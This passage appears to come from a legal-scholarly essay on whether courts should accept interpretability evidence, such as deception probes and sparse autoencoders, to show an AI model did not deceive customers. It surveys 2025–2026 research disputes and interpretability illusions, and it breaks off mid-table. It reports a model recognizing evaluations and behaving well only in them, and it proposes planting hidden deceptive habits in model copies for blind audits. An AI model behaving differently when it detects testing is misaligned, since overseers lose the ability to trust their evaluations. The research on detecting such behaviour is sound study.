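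These cases suggest that the number of dissenters matters less than what they dispute and whether anyone has answered them. Budowle knew the technique, published his reasons and objected to how the prosecution wanted to use it. One critic like that should count for more than a hundred researchers who have no interest in interpretability. A judge also must not let a few individuals veto a well-supported consensus, as the dissent in *Nieves* complained the New Jersey Supreme Court had done.

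Sceptics can have stakes too. Louis Gerstman, the usual critic in the voiceprint cases, often testified for parties opposing the technique. Hendrycks helped to develop the top-down approach he recommends over mechanistic interpretability, and Rudin has spent much of her career building the transparent models she wants people to use instead. These stakes don't make them wrong, but it would be unfair to discount Nash for his commitments and ignore theirs.

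Perfectly neutral experts may be impossible to find, because people rarely learn a technical subject without caring how it turns out. A more practical approach is to look for agreement between people with conflicting interests. If Casper and the developer's own engineers agreed on a test in advance and then accepted its result, a judge could rely on that more safely than on the opinion of a neutral professor who had only just learned about probes.

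### The flood case without the developer's witnesses

On this view, the developer's engineers could testify about how the probe works and what it recorded, but they could not establish that the relevant community accepts it. The developer would need other witnesses to say that a low score shows a model was honest, and would struggle to find them. Nanda's doubts apply directly to that claim, and independent work on other models cannot establish this probe's miss rate. The judge should therefore exclude the score.

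The latent should also stay out. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such small parts explain much, and the specialists reached a similar conclusion in their own review, though they started from a very different position.

If the probe did well in the blind test described above, a judge who followed DiFiore might still admit it based on that test and the developer's earlier studies, much as New York admitted TrueAllele. A judge who followed Rivera would first want outsiders to examine the monitoring code and the probe's training data. For a civil case, DiFiore's approach seems good enough, provided the customer's expert chose the conversations and somebody independent judged which answers were deceptive.

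## Accepted for what use? The 2025 dispute over sparse autoencoders

Whichever community a judge chooses, they still have to decide what to ask it. The question "Do you accept sparse autoencoders?" is ambiguous. Experts could take it to ask whether a model's activations are built from simpler parts that people can understand, whether a sparse autoencoder actually finds those parts, or whether it is suitable for a particular use. The use matters because a tool that helps researchers come up with theories may be no good for showing that a model didn't deceive a customer.

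The court decisions mostly tie acceptance to a particular use. Blackmun's full-moon example described a method that suits one purpose and not another, and DiFiore worried that a laboratory had analysed samples smaller than any it had tested. The use matters for interpretability methods too. In 2025, people who had built and studied SAEs disagreed publicly about what they were good for.

### How researchers train an SAE

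An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of latent values, f, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder has a fixed direction for each latent, which is a list of numbers as long as x. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. In a common version:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

W and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all four to make the following total as small as possible over a huge number of activations:

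(sum of squared differences between x and x̂) + λ × (number of active latents)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up to have one fewer active latent. Other versions measure sparsity differently or fix the number of active latents in advance.

With the toy activations from earlier, 2, 0 and −1, and a λ of 0.01, an SAE could use one latent with the direction (1, 0, 0) and another with (0, 0, −1). With values of 2 and 1, they rebuild the activations perfectly, and the penalty is 0.02. Dropping the second latent would reduce the penalty by 0.01 but add an error of 1, so the SAE keeps it. But a single latent with the direction (1, 0, −0.5) and a value of 2 also rebuilds the activations perfectly, and its penalty is only 0.01.

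This could cause trouble in the flood case. Suppose the first latent stands for insurance and the second for deception, and the two concepts often occur together in the training text. The SAE can then reduce the penalty by learning a combined latent for deception about insurance. The latent labelled "deception" would be zero in the conversations the court cares about, even if the model was deceiving people in them, a failure researchers call **absorption**.

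In a discussion on X, Neel Nanda said that researchers initially hoped SAEs would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break the activations down completely. The developer's argument depends on this complete breakdown. If an SAE had a separate latent for every concept in the model, with nothing left over, a zero on the deception latent would be good evidence that deception was absent.

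It is hard to check whether an SAE has succeeded, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. For a long time, researchers mostly compared SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. These scores are easy to improve, but it is hard to tell what an improvement means. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also do well on some of the usual measures.

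### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to achieve something ambitious, they should already be competitive on some practical task. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including those with a jailbreak (wording meant to get around the model's safety training).

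They expected SAEs to have an advantage on this task. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer of these patterns and so work better on new kinds of requests.

The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data and different innocent instructions, such as putting the text in capitals.

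They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on data like its training set and just over 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set.

None of the SAE probes matched this. The team tried the single best latent and combinations of 2 to 50. It also retrained the SAEs on chat conversations, in case the originals had seen too little chat text. This helped, but not enough. With five or more latents, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred worse than the linear probe to the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

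The SAEs lost information, which was part of the problem. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction had an AUROC only about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new requests. A developer who tested an SAE only on familiar conversations would hardly notice this loss, but it could still affect the insurance conversations.

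The linear probe's impressive score wouldn't be enough to support the developer's other reading, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks deceptive answers above honest ones. Suppose that in insurance conversations the developer's probe gave every honest answer 0.01 and every deceptive answer 0.08. The AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet an alarm set at 0.1 would miss every deceptive answer. The developer's claim is about a score below 0.1, so the developer needs the probe's miss rate at that threshold.

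### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority and thought the field had probably invested too much in it, but they did not call SAEs useless or say that nobody should work on them. They wrote that the probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own", and that several disappointing results together had changed their minds.

They were also unsure why the SAE probes had lost. The model might not treat harmful intent as a single concept, in which case an SAE could be working correctly and still have no latent for it. Or the model might have the concept and the SAE might have failed to learn it. Which explanation is right matters a great deal for judging the technique, but not for someone who wants to detect harmful requests today.

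The team did find the SAEs useful in preparing the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes. They noted that this slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns.

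### Probing 113 datasets and steering

A single task could have been a bad choice for SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent of the DeepMind post.

Their main test simulated how a practitioner would choose a tool. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on a model's activations, picked whichever did best on validation data, and tested it on new examples. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. This avoids the common mistake of trying dozens of SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the final test.

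With plenty of balanced data, the process picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs:

- When training examples were scarce or came mostly from one class, adding SAE probes to the options gave no meaningful improvement.
- When some of the training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression.
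- On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language, logistic regression generally did better.

The team also reported that the apparent advantages of SAEs shrank or disappeared when compared with better baselines. SAE probes that combined information from a whole passage beat baselines that used only the last token on about 20% of the datasets. That fell to about 9% when the researchers let the baselines use the whole passage too. An SAE latent also helped them find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but ordinary probes found the same problem when used more carefully.

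In a third study, *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for steering Gemma models to write about a chosen concept and methods for detecting concepts in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between the average activations on text with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

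Some results favored SAEs. Smith and colleagues mentioned an Anthropic study in which SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology, and another in which SAEs helped stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. But they also reported that Apollo Research had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. That result is the closest to the flood case, and it suggests that the developer's second instrument is worse than its first.

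### Whether the experiments tested SAEs

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, was glad that the DeepMind team had run its experiments but thought it had drawn the wrong lesson. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, with understandable latents and nothing missing, might not produce probes that transfer better than ordinary ones. The experiment tested the interesting hypothesis that a classifier generalizes better when it relies on a few sensible concepts, but that hypothesis could be false however good the SAE is.

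Nanda replied that he also had other reasons for changing his mind. Several attempts at practical tasks had failed, SAEs had known defects such as absorption and missing concepts, and most of the successes seemed niche. He would have been happy if SAE probes had performed almost as well as the linear probe, but he thought the gap implied that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. He admitted that his own team disagreed about how much the probing result should count.

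Marks accepted much of this but thought some of the evidence counted against interpretability in general, because if an ordinary classifier does as well as an SAE on a task, the task doesn't need interpretability. Marks counted linear probes among the ordinary methods when people use them only as classifiers and don't study the direction they find. Another example was Anthropic's auditing experiment with the hidden objective, where searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline.

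Marks has the better argument about SAEs as a technique. The DeepMind team had itself become less sure that even an ideal SAE should have outperformed a linear probe. But Nanda has the better argument about their use, because someone who wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples should train a linear probe, whatever the reason the SAE did worse. A court usually has to decide about a particular use, so Nanda's evidence would matter more there.

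They also disagreed about where SAEs might eventually be useful. Marks guessed that only about 35% of interpretability's value came from discovering unexpected problems. He thought most of it would come from overseeing a model's thinking when nobody has data that isolate the kind of thinking in question. One of his examples was distinguishing a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it expects a person to believe.

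In one experiment, Marks and others started with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They found the SAE latents that seemed to represent gender and removed their influence, without any labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that this made the task less impressive, but still thought SAEs could help where no such shortcut exists. A commenter doubted that the problem would often arise if people made a serious effort to collect suitable data.

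The flood case is an example of the problem Marks had in mind, since researchers lack reliable labels for deception that nobody told the model to commit. An SAE might help because it doesn't need labels. But measuring how often the latent misses deception would require those labels, which is a problem for the developer. So it is hardest to prove anything in court with an SAE in the situation where it would be most useful to a researcher.

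### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By the end of 2025, the dispute had shifted to what interpretability research should aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said that the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead pick practical problems in AI safety, start with the simplest methods, and judge its progress by results on concrete tasks.

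Their main example involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts. SAEs did not produce a better one, despite the work that had gone into using them to find clean directions for concepts.

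Nanda and colleagues still called SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". They thought that once a researcher knows what to look for, building a dataset to study it is usually better than using an SAE. They mentioned a counterexample in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, although the SAE did worse than the alternative when the data were only in English.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had led an earlier paper on scaling up SAEs, replied a few days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which defended the goal of fully understanding networks. Gao argued that people who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. Gao compared this with using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing.

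Gao's main example was a method of training models in which most connections are zero, and SAEs were not central to the plan. Gao said the method could explain simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas a well-known 2022 study had needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But the method requires new models, and Gao conceded that it could not itself scale to the most capable ones.

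Gao argued that researchers could measure progress towards full understanding, because every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests they can think of. That is a reasonable argument for doing more research, but it is also quite damaging to the developer, because it means that a leading optimist did not think any technique could yet do what the developer needs its SAE to do.

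### How Anthropic used SAEs in 2026

Anthropic continued to find SAEs useful. In the June *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them a valuable tool for characterizing safety-relevant behaviour in the company's models. Researchers typically find a conversation in which a model behaved worryingly, check which latents were active, and investigate those. They can then use a latent to monitor other conversations.

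They also described two practical problems. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of latent values, and many latents respond to things unrelated to safety, such as syntax. They tried averaging activations over a whole turn before training the SAE. When a test model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest latent was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

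A judge model preferred the new latents as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95%. This result is preliminary, and even if it holds up, it shows that the latents describe turns well, not that they catch every wrong answer.

Anthropic has also developed tools that compete with SAEs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The team included Kantamneni, who had led the negative study of SAE probes, and Marks, who had objected to the DeepMind team's conclusions. The researchers used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and used other methods to check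 what they found.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term goal of fully decomposing networks, towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Part of the reason was a growing need for forensic investigations of model misbehavior, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. The people who do this work may become the nearest equivalent to the forensic video analysts in *Puloka*, though for now they are investigating their own employer's models.

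### The return to neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023), some of the first influential work on SAEs for language models, argued that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. For example, a single neuron in one image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2026, several groups questioned this argument.

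In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many parts of a model they needed to explain a simple behaviour, such as following "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They ranked the parts by importance, kept the top ones, and replaced the rest with their average values. If the model still strongly preferred the right verb, the parts they kept were enough to explain the behaviour.

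Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues found that this was partly because researchers had measured the output of a whole layer, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Measuring the neurons directly made the explanation about 100 times smaller, and a better way of ranking their importance closed the rest of the gap. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results, and the method required no SAE training.

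Arora and Wu had also led *AxBench*, an earlier study that criticized SAEs. Their later result is about tracing how a model produces an answer, and they acknowledged that a reasonably complete explanation still involves too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

The boldest claim came in October, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its most famous examples of tangled neurons, including one he had helped to discover. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He cautioned that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activations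 are given.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92% of the neurons they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then described what individual neurons did. Using only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

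The first published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), came within weeks and applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. For each token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, there may be far too many for anyone to check. The reply did not test the 90% estimate.

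Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a more moderate conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that they contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Part 2* (2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same problem SAEs had run into in 2025.

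This work suggests that the general idea of understandable parts is sounder, and that SAEs are less necessary for finding them, than they had seemed. But it doesn't give the developer a better way to prove that deception was absent. If a model has a million neurons, each with two poles, and researchers don't understand 3% of the poles, something could go unnoticed in 60,000 places.

Commercial interests are also involved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These interests are no reason to dismiss the work, especially as anyone can test its claims on open models, but a judge should be glad that outsiders have started testing them.

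Changes this fast cause problems for any court that relies on acceptance. In about a year and a half, SAEs for language models went from a promising new method to one that a leading team was setting aside. Many lawsuits take longer than that, so an expert's report could fairly summarize the field when a case begins and be badly out of date by the trial.

### Who accepts SAEs for which use

The disagreement looks much smaller when the question is about a specific use. The table covers only people who have worked with SAEs and published their views, so it is not a survey.

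| Use | Who accepts SAEs for it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Generating hypotheses about a model | Nanda and colleagues, Marks, and Der and colleagues | Cheaper methods may do as well |
| Debugging a dataset | Smith and colleagues; Kantamneni and colleagues found SAEs convenient | Ordinary probes can find many of the same problems |
| Monitoring for a known behaviour | Der and colleagues use latents this way | Linear probes usually did better in the 2025 comparisons |
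| Proving that a property is absent | None of them | SAEs lose information and miss concepts |

The first two uses hardly need a court's approval. Suppose the customer's expert notices in an SAE that a latent related to closing a sale is often active when the model answers questions about coverage. The expert runs 500 conversations with an instruction to sell policies and 500 without it, and finds that the model gives far more wrong answers with the instruction. The jury can hear about those conversations without hearing about the SAE, much as police can act on a tip without showing that the tipster is reliable.

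Dataset debugging could help the customer in the same way. If an SAE showed that the deceptive examples used to train the developer's probe all ended in question marks, anyone could confirm this by reading the examples.

Acceptance of SAEs is divided mainly over their use in monitoring. A company can reasonably use an SAE latent as one alarm among several. But someone offering the latent's readings in court would have to explain why they had not used a linear probe, and the 2025 results make that hard when labelled examples are available.

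Nobody in the dispute defended the use that the developer needs. If a judge asked these researchers whether a zero on one latent showed that a model was honest, they would probably all say no. But if the judge asked only whether they accepted SAEs, they would disagree with each other, and the judge might conclude that the method was too controversial to admit.

### What would settle the disagreement

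More comparisons like those from 2025 would not settle the dispute, because Marks could raise the same objection to each. If a linear probe can outperform even a perfect SAE, then its better score is little evidence of how good the SAE is. A better test would use a task where a good SAE should help and nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour.

Researchers could train 120 copies of a model and give 60 of them a hidden habit of misleading customers in certain situations. Several teams would then examine every copy and judge whether it had a hidden habit, without being told what the habit was or which copies had it. One team could use SAEs, another could use neurons, and a third could only talk to the models. No team should see the training data, because Anthropic's auditing experiment showed how much a search of the data can reveal.

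The comparison between teams would show whether SAEs add anything to simpler methods. Marks and Nanda should both find it fair, since both were interested in testing whether a tool helps people understand or debug a model. The SAE team's mistakes would also matter for the flood case. If the team cleared none of the 60 models that had the habit, its true rate of such mistakes would probably be below 5%, since a team with a 5% rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no such mistakes (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

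Even then, the developer would have evidence about what skilled investigators can do with a whole SAE and plenty of time. It would need a separate test to learn what one latent shows in one conversation. Habits that researchers plant may also be easier to find than those that develop on their own, so a good result would be most convincing for deception similar to the kind they planted.

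## Do specialists catch their own errors? The record of interpretability illusions

A judge who relies on specialists assumes that they notice when a method misleads them. The judge can check this to some extent, because researchers have documented **interpretability illusions**, results that look like correct explanations of a model but come from the method or the data. In an early example, saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized a model's weights. Later cases involve activation patching, probes, sparse autoencoders and the labels people give to parts of a network.

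### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers often label a neuron or latent by reading the sentences that activate it most, which is probably how the developer's latent got the label "deception".

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried the method at Google on BERT, an influential early language model. Neuron 221 in the final layer looked easy to label. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. But the top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described events, and the top sentences from novels described people taking out things like a business card or a walkie-talkie.

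To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained randomly chosen sentences, and others contained sentences that strongly activated either a neuron or a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons. The annotators didn't know which kind of set they were reading. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The samples were small (25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions), but if an arbitrary mixture seems meaningful as often as a neuron does, the apparent meaning is weak evidence that the network uses that neuron for that concept.

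The illusion arises mostly from the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in a given direction have a different theme in each dataset. The researchers did find some directions that corresponded to a concept, but some of these did so only within one dataset.

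They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Some later researchers did something similar. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, a 2024 study of how attention and neurons interact, checked that its examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection, but acknowledged that the illusion could still occur. In the flood case, a label based on news articles might describe the latent badly in conversations about insurance, so the developer would need to test the label on those too.

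### Waking a dormant pathway

Activation patching can also mislead researchers, although it seems safer because they change something inside the model and observe the effect. They often patch only one direction, a fixed combination of activations. **Distributed alignment search** (DAS) finds this direction by training it until the patch has the desired effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work through a pathway that is normally inactive.

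Two activations are enough to show how. Suppose the first is 1 when the text is about the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it is about the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is 0 for both texts, but the model would answer "Paris" if it were ever positive. The activations are then (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum, and they have no influence on the answer. A researcher could patch from the Eiffel Tower text into the Colosseum text in four ways:

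- Patching the first activation gives (1, 0). The answer stays the same because nothing reads that number.
- Patching the second replaces 0 with 0.
- Patching both gives (1, 0) again, so the answer still stays the same.
- Patching the diagonal direction, which mixes the two equally, adds half of the difference between the texts to each activation. The difference is 2 on the first activation, so the result is (−1 + 1, 0 + 1) = (0, 1). The second activation is now positive, and the model answers "Paris".

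The patch turned a difference the model ignores into one it responds to. Someone who patched only the diagonal would wrongly conclude that the model stores the landmark's location there.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small, which can complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" with "Mary". They trained a direction in an MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons), even though earlier work tracing how the model keeps track of which name comes first had found no significant role for that layer. On their scale, 0% means a patch leaves the model's preference for the right name unchanged, and 100% means it removes the preference on average.

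Patching the learned direction scored 46.7%, but patching the whole layer scored −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened the right answer. As a further control, the researchers removed the part of the direction that no later component uses, and the score fell to 13.5%. A direction learned in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same control, scoring 140.7% before the unused part was removed and 127.5% after.

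### The reply from the method's creators

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which they had developed. They denied that these effects were illusions and tried the critics' control on the critics' own toy network. That network copies its input to the first and third of its three hidden units and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. Makelov and colleagues had used the third unit as their example of a genuine direction because it carries the input to the output.

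The third unit fails the control. If the input is 1 and the researcher patches in that unit's value from an input of 5, the output is 5, as it should be. If the researcher removes the unread part of that direction, the output is only 1.8, so 20% of the effect remains. Wu and colleagues argued that this will happen often, because activations normally vary in some ways that later layers ignore. They regarded a newly activated pathway as an interesting fact about the network.

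They also thought the experiments were weak. The patch that scored 46.7% changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. A second experiment, on factual recall, trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the first complaint, arguing that several parts of a model usually contribute to an answer, so a part can be important even if patching it removes half of the model's preference without changing its answer.

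Wu and colleagues are right that the control can't define what an illusion is, but the comparison with the whole layer doesn't depend on that control. If replacing the whole layer has almost no effect, the layer contributes little to the difference between those answers, even if changing one part of it can have a large effect. The critics' warning matters more to a court, which would want to know what the model did rather than what a researcher could make it do.

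The two sides also cooperated. Wu and colleagues thanked all three critics for comments on a draft and called their work "extremely valuable". Atticus Geiger had helped to develop the method and write the reply, but he also coauthored the conference version of the critics' paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (November 2026) returned to DAS with a more general explanation of why a learned direction often changes a model's answer more than the whole set of activations that contains it.

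They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1, one part can move it by 3 as long as the rest moves it by −2. DAS is usually trained to favor larger effects, so it tends to pick the part that moves the answer by 3. The size of that effect is partly a result of the training target and doesn't show that the model relies heavily on that part.

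In six small models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At one word in a film review, patching the whole activation moved the answer 9% as far as switching the entire review did, while patching only the learned direction moved it 86% as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of patching the whole activation, the directions' effects stayed close to it.

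They also found an error in the code for CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark that ranks methods of this kind. The code swapped the word positions of the two inputs, which mattered on 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting the error raised some simpler methods' scores to about the level of patching everything, though DAS still scored higher. This is the kind of software error the court in *Pickett* worried about.

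### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) gave SAEs a test similar to the one saliency maps had failed. They replaced the weights of several Pythia language models with random numbers, keeping the trained word representations in one version, and trained SAEs on the activations. The other versions had learned nothing about language, so their SAE latents shouldn't have looked like learned concepts.

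The team scored the latents with a widely used method. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they share. A language model then uses that description to judge whether highlighted words activated the latent. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. As a control, the team replaced each word's representation with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

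The control suggests an explanation. A random network responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "river" even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. The latent is easy to describe and gets a good score. The random networks' latents tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The SAEs captured some of what the trained models had learned, but the scores didn't reflect it.

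Heap and colleagues stressed that they were not claiming SAEs find only what a random network contains. They originally titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the later title, which is about the metrics, fits their evidence better.

Specialists had already used this control in 2023, when Anthropic compared SAEs on a trained and a random one-layer model. The scores distinguished the two well. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smaller models, but the gap between trained and random models was narrower at larger sizes. Anthropic's test was sensible, but its models were too small to reveal the problem.

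### A test with an answer key

No one has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features. They used 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They also gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

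In the more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Yet all four reconstructed the activations reasonably well, explaining about 71% of the variance. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the others still recovered almost none.

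The SAEs mostly found the common directions and missed the rare ones. This is a problem for the developer in the flood case, because deception is presumably rarer than grammar or insurance vocabulary. As with the random one-layer model, SAEs had done well on an easier version of the test. Earlier tests with artificial data had typically used about twice as many directions as numbers, while this test used 32 times as many.

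The team then trained SAEs on real models, including Gemma 2 2B, while limiting what they could learn. In the most successful version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability (ordinary SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for detecting concepts (against 0.72) and 0.73 for editing facts (against 0.72).

These results are less damning than they sound, because a latent's direction can stay fairly close to a random one and still reflect a lot of learning. The team's limit would allow a direction to have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature (1 would be identical), while a random direction in Gemma 2 2B would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAE scored only about 0.6 on editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluations, not giving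 "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### The dead salmon and its statistical remedy

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan measures so many places that some will seem to respond by chance, and the analyses did not correct for this.

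*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, since saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It turns the random-weights check into a statistical test. Researchers apply a method to the trained model and to many random copies, then calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

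Suppose the developer's probe catches 70% of deceptive answers, and 3 of 20 probes trained on random copies do at least as well. Then p is 4/21, or about 0.19. Researchers usually want p below 0.05. With 20 copies, the developer could reach that only if none of the probes trained on them did as well as the original (1/21 ≈ 0.048).

The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each:

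- Probes on every layer of BERT did better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- For locating places on a map, the word representations alone contained a lot of information, but the final layers of the trained model, a small Pythia, clearly beat the random ones.

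A probe that fails the test can still be useful. The film-review probe could classify reviews, but its success didn't show that BERT had computed their sentiment, because the words alone might have been enough. A deception probe that failed might still have a low miss rate, but it would be poor evidence about what the developer's model was computing.

Random copies don't help with another problem the paper describes, that several explanations can fit equally well. For example, a network might have two units that both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher could switch off the second unit, see that the network still works, and conclude that the first is the mechanism. Another could switch off the first and conclude that the second is the mechanism. Both explanations pass this common test, so two honest experts could contradict each other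 in court.

A better experiment would set the first unit to 1 when the input is 0. The output would then be 1, contradicting the explanation based only on the second unit. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which experiment will tell the explanations apart. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits, along with the uncertainty. It exempts exploratory work, which only has to produce hypotheses.

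### Who found the problems, and how long it took

The dates in the table start from early influential work because it is hard to say when a method came into wide use. For SAEs on language models, the starting date is September 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* came out. "Insiders" are people who had already worked on the same kind of method or were trying to use it.

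| Method and problem | Early use | Problem published | Delay | Finders |
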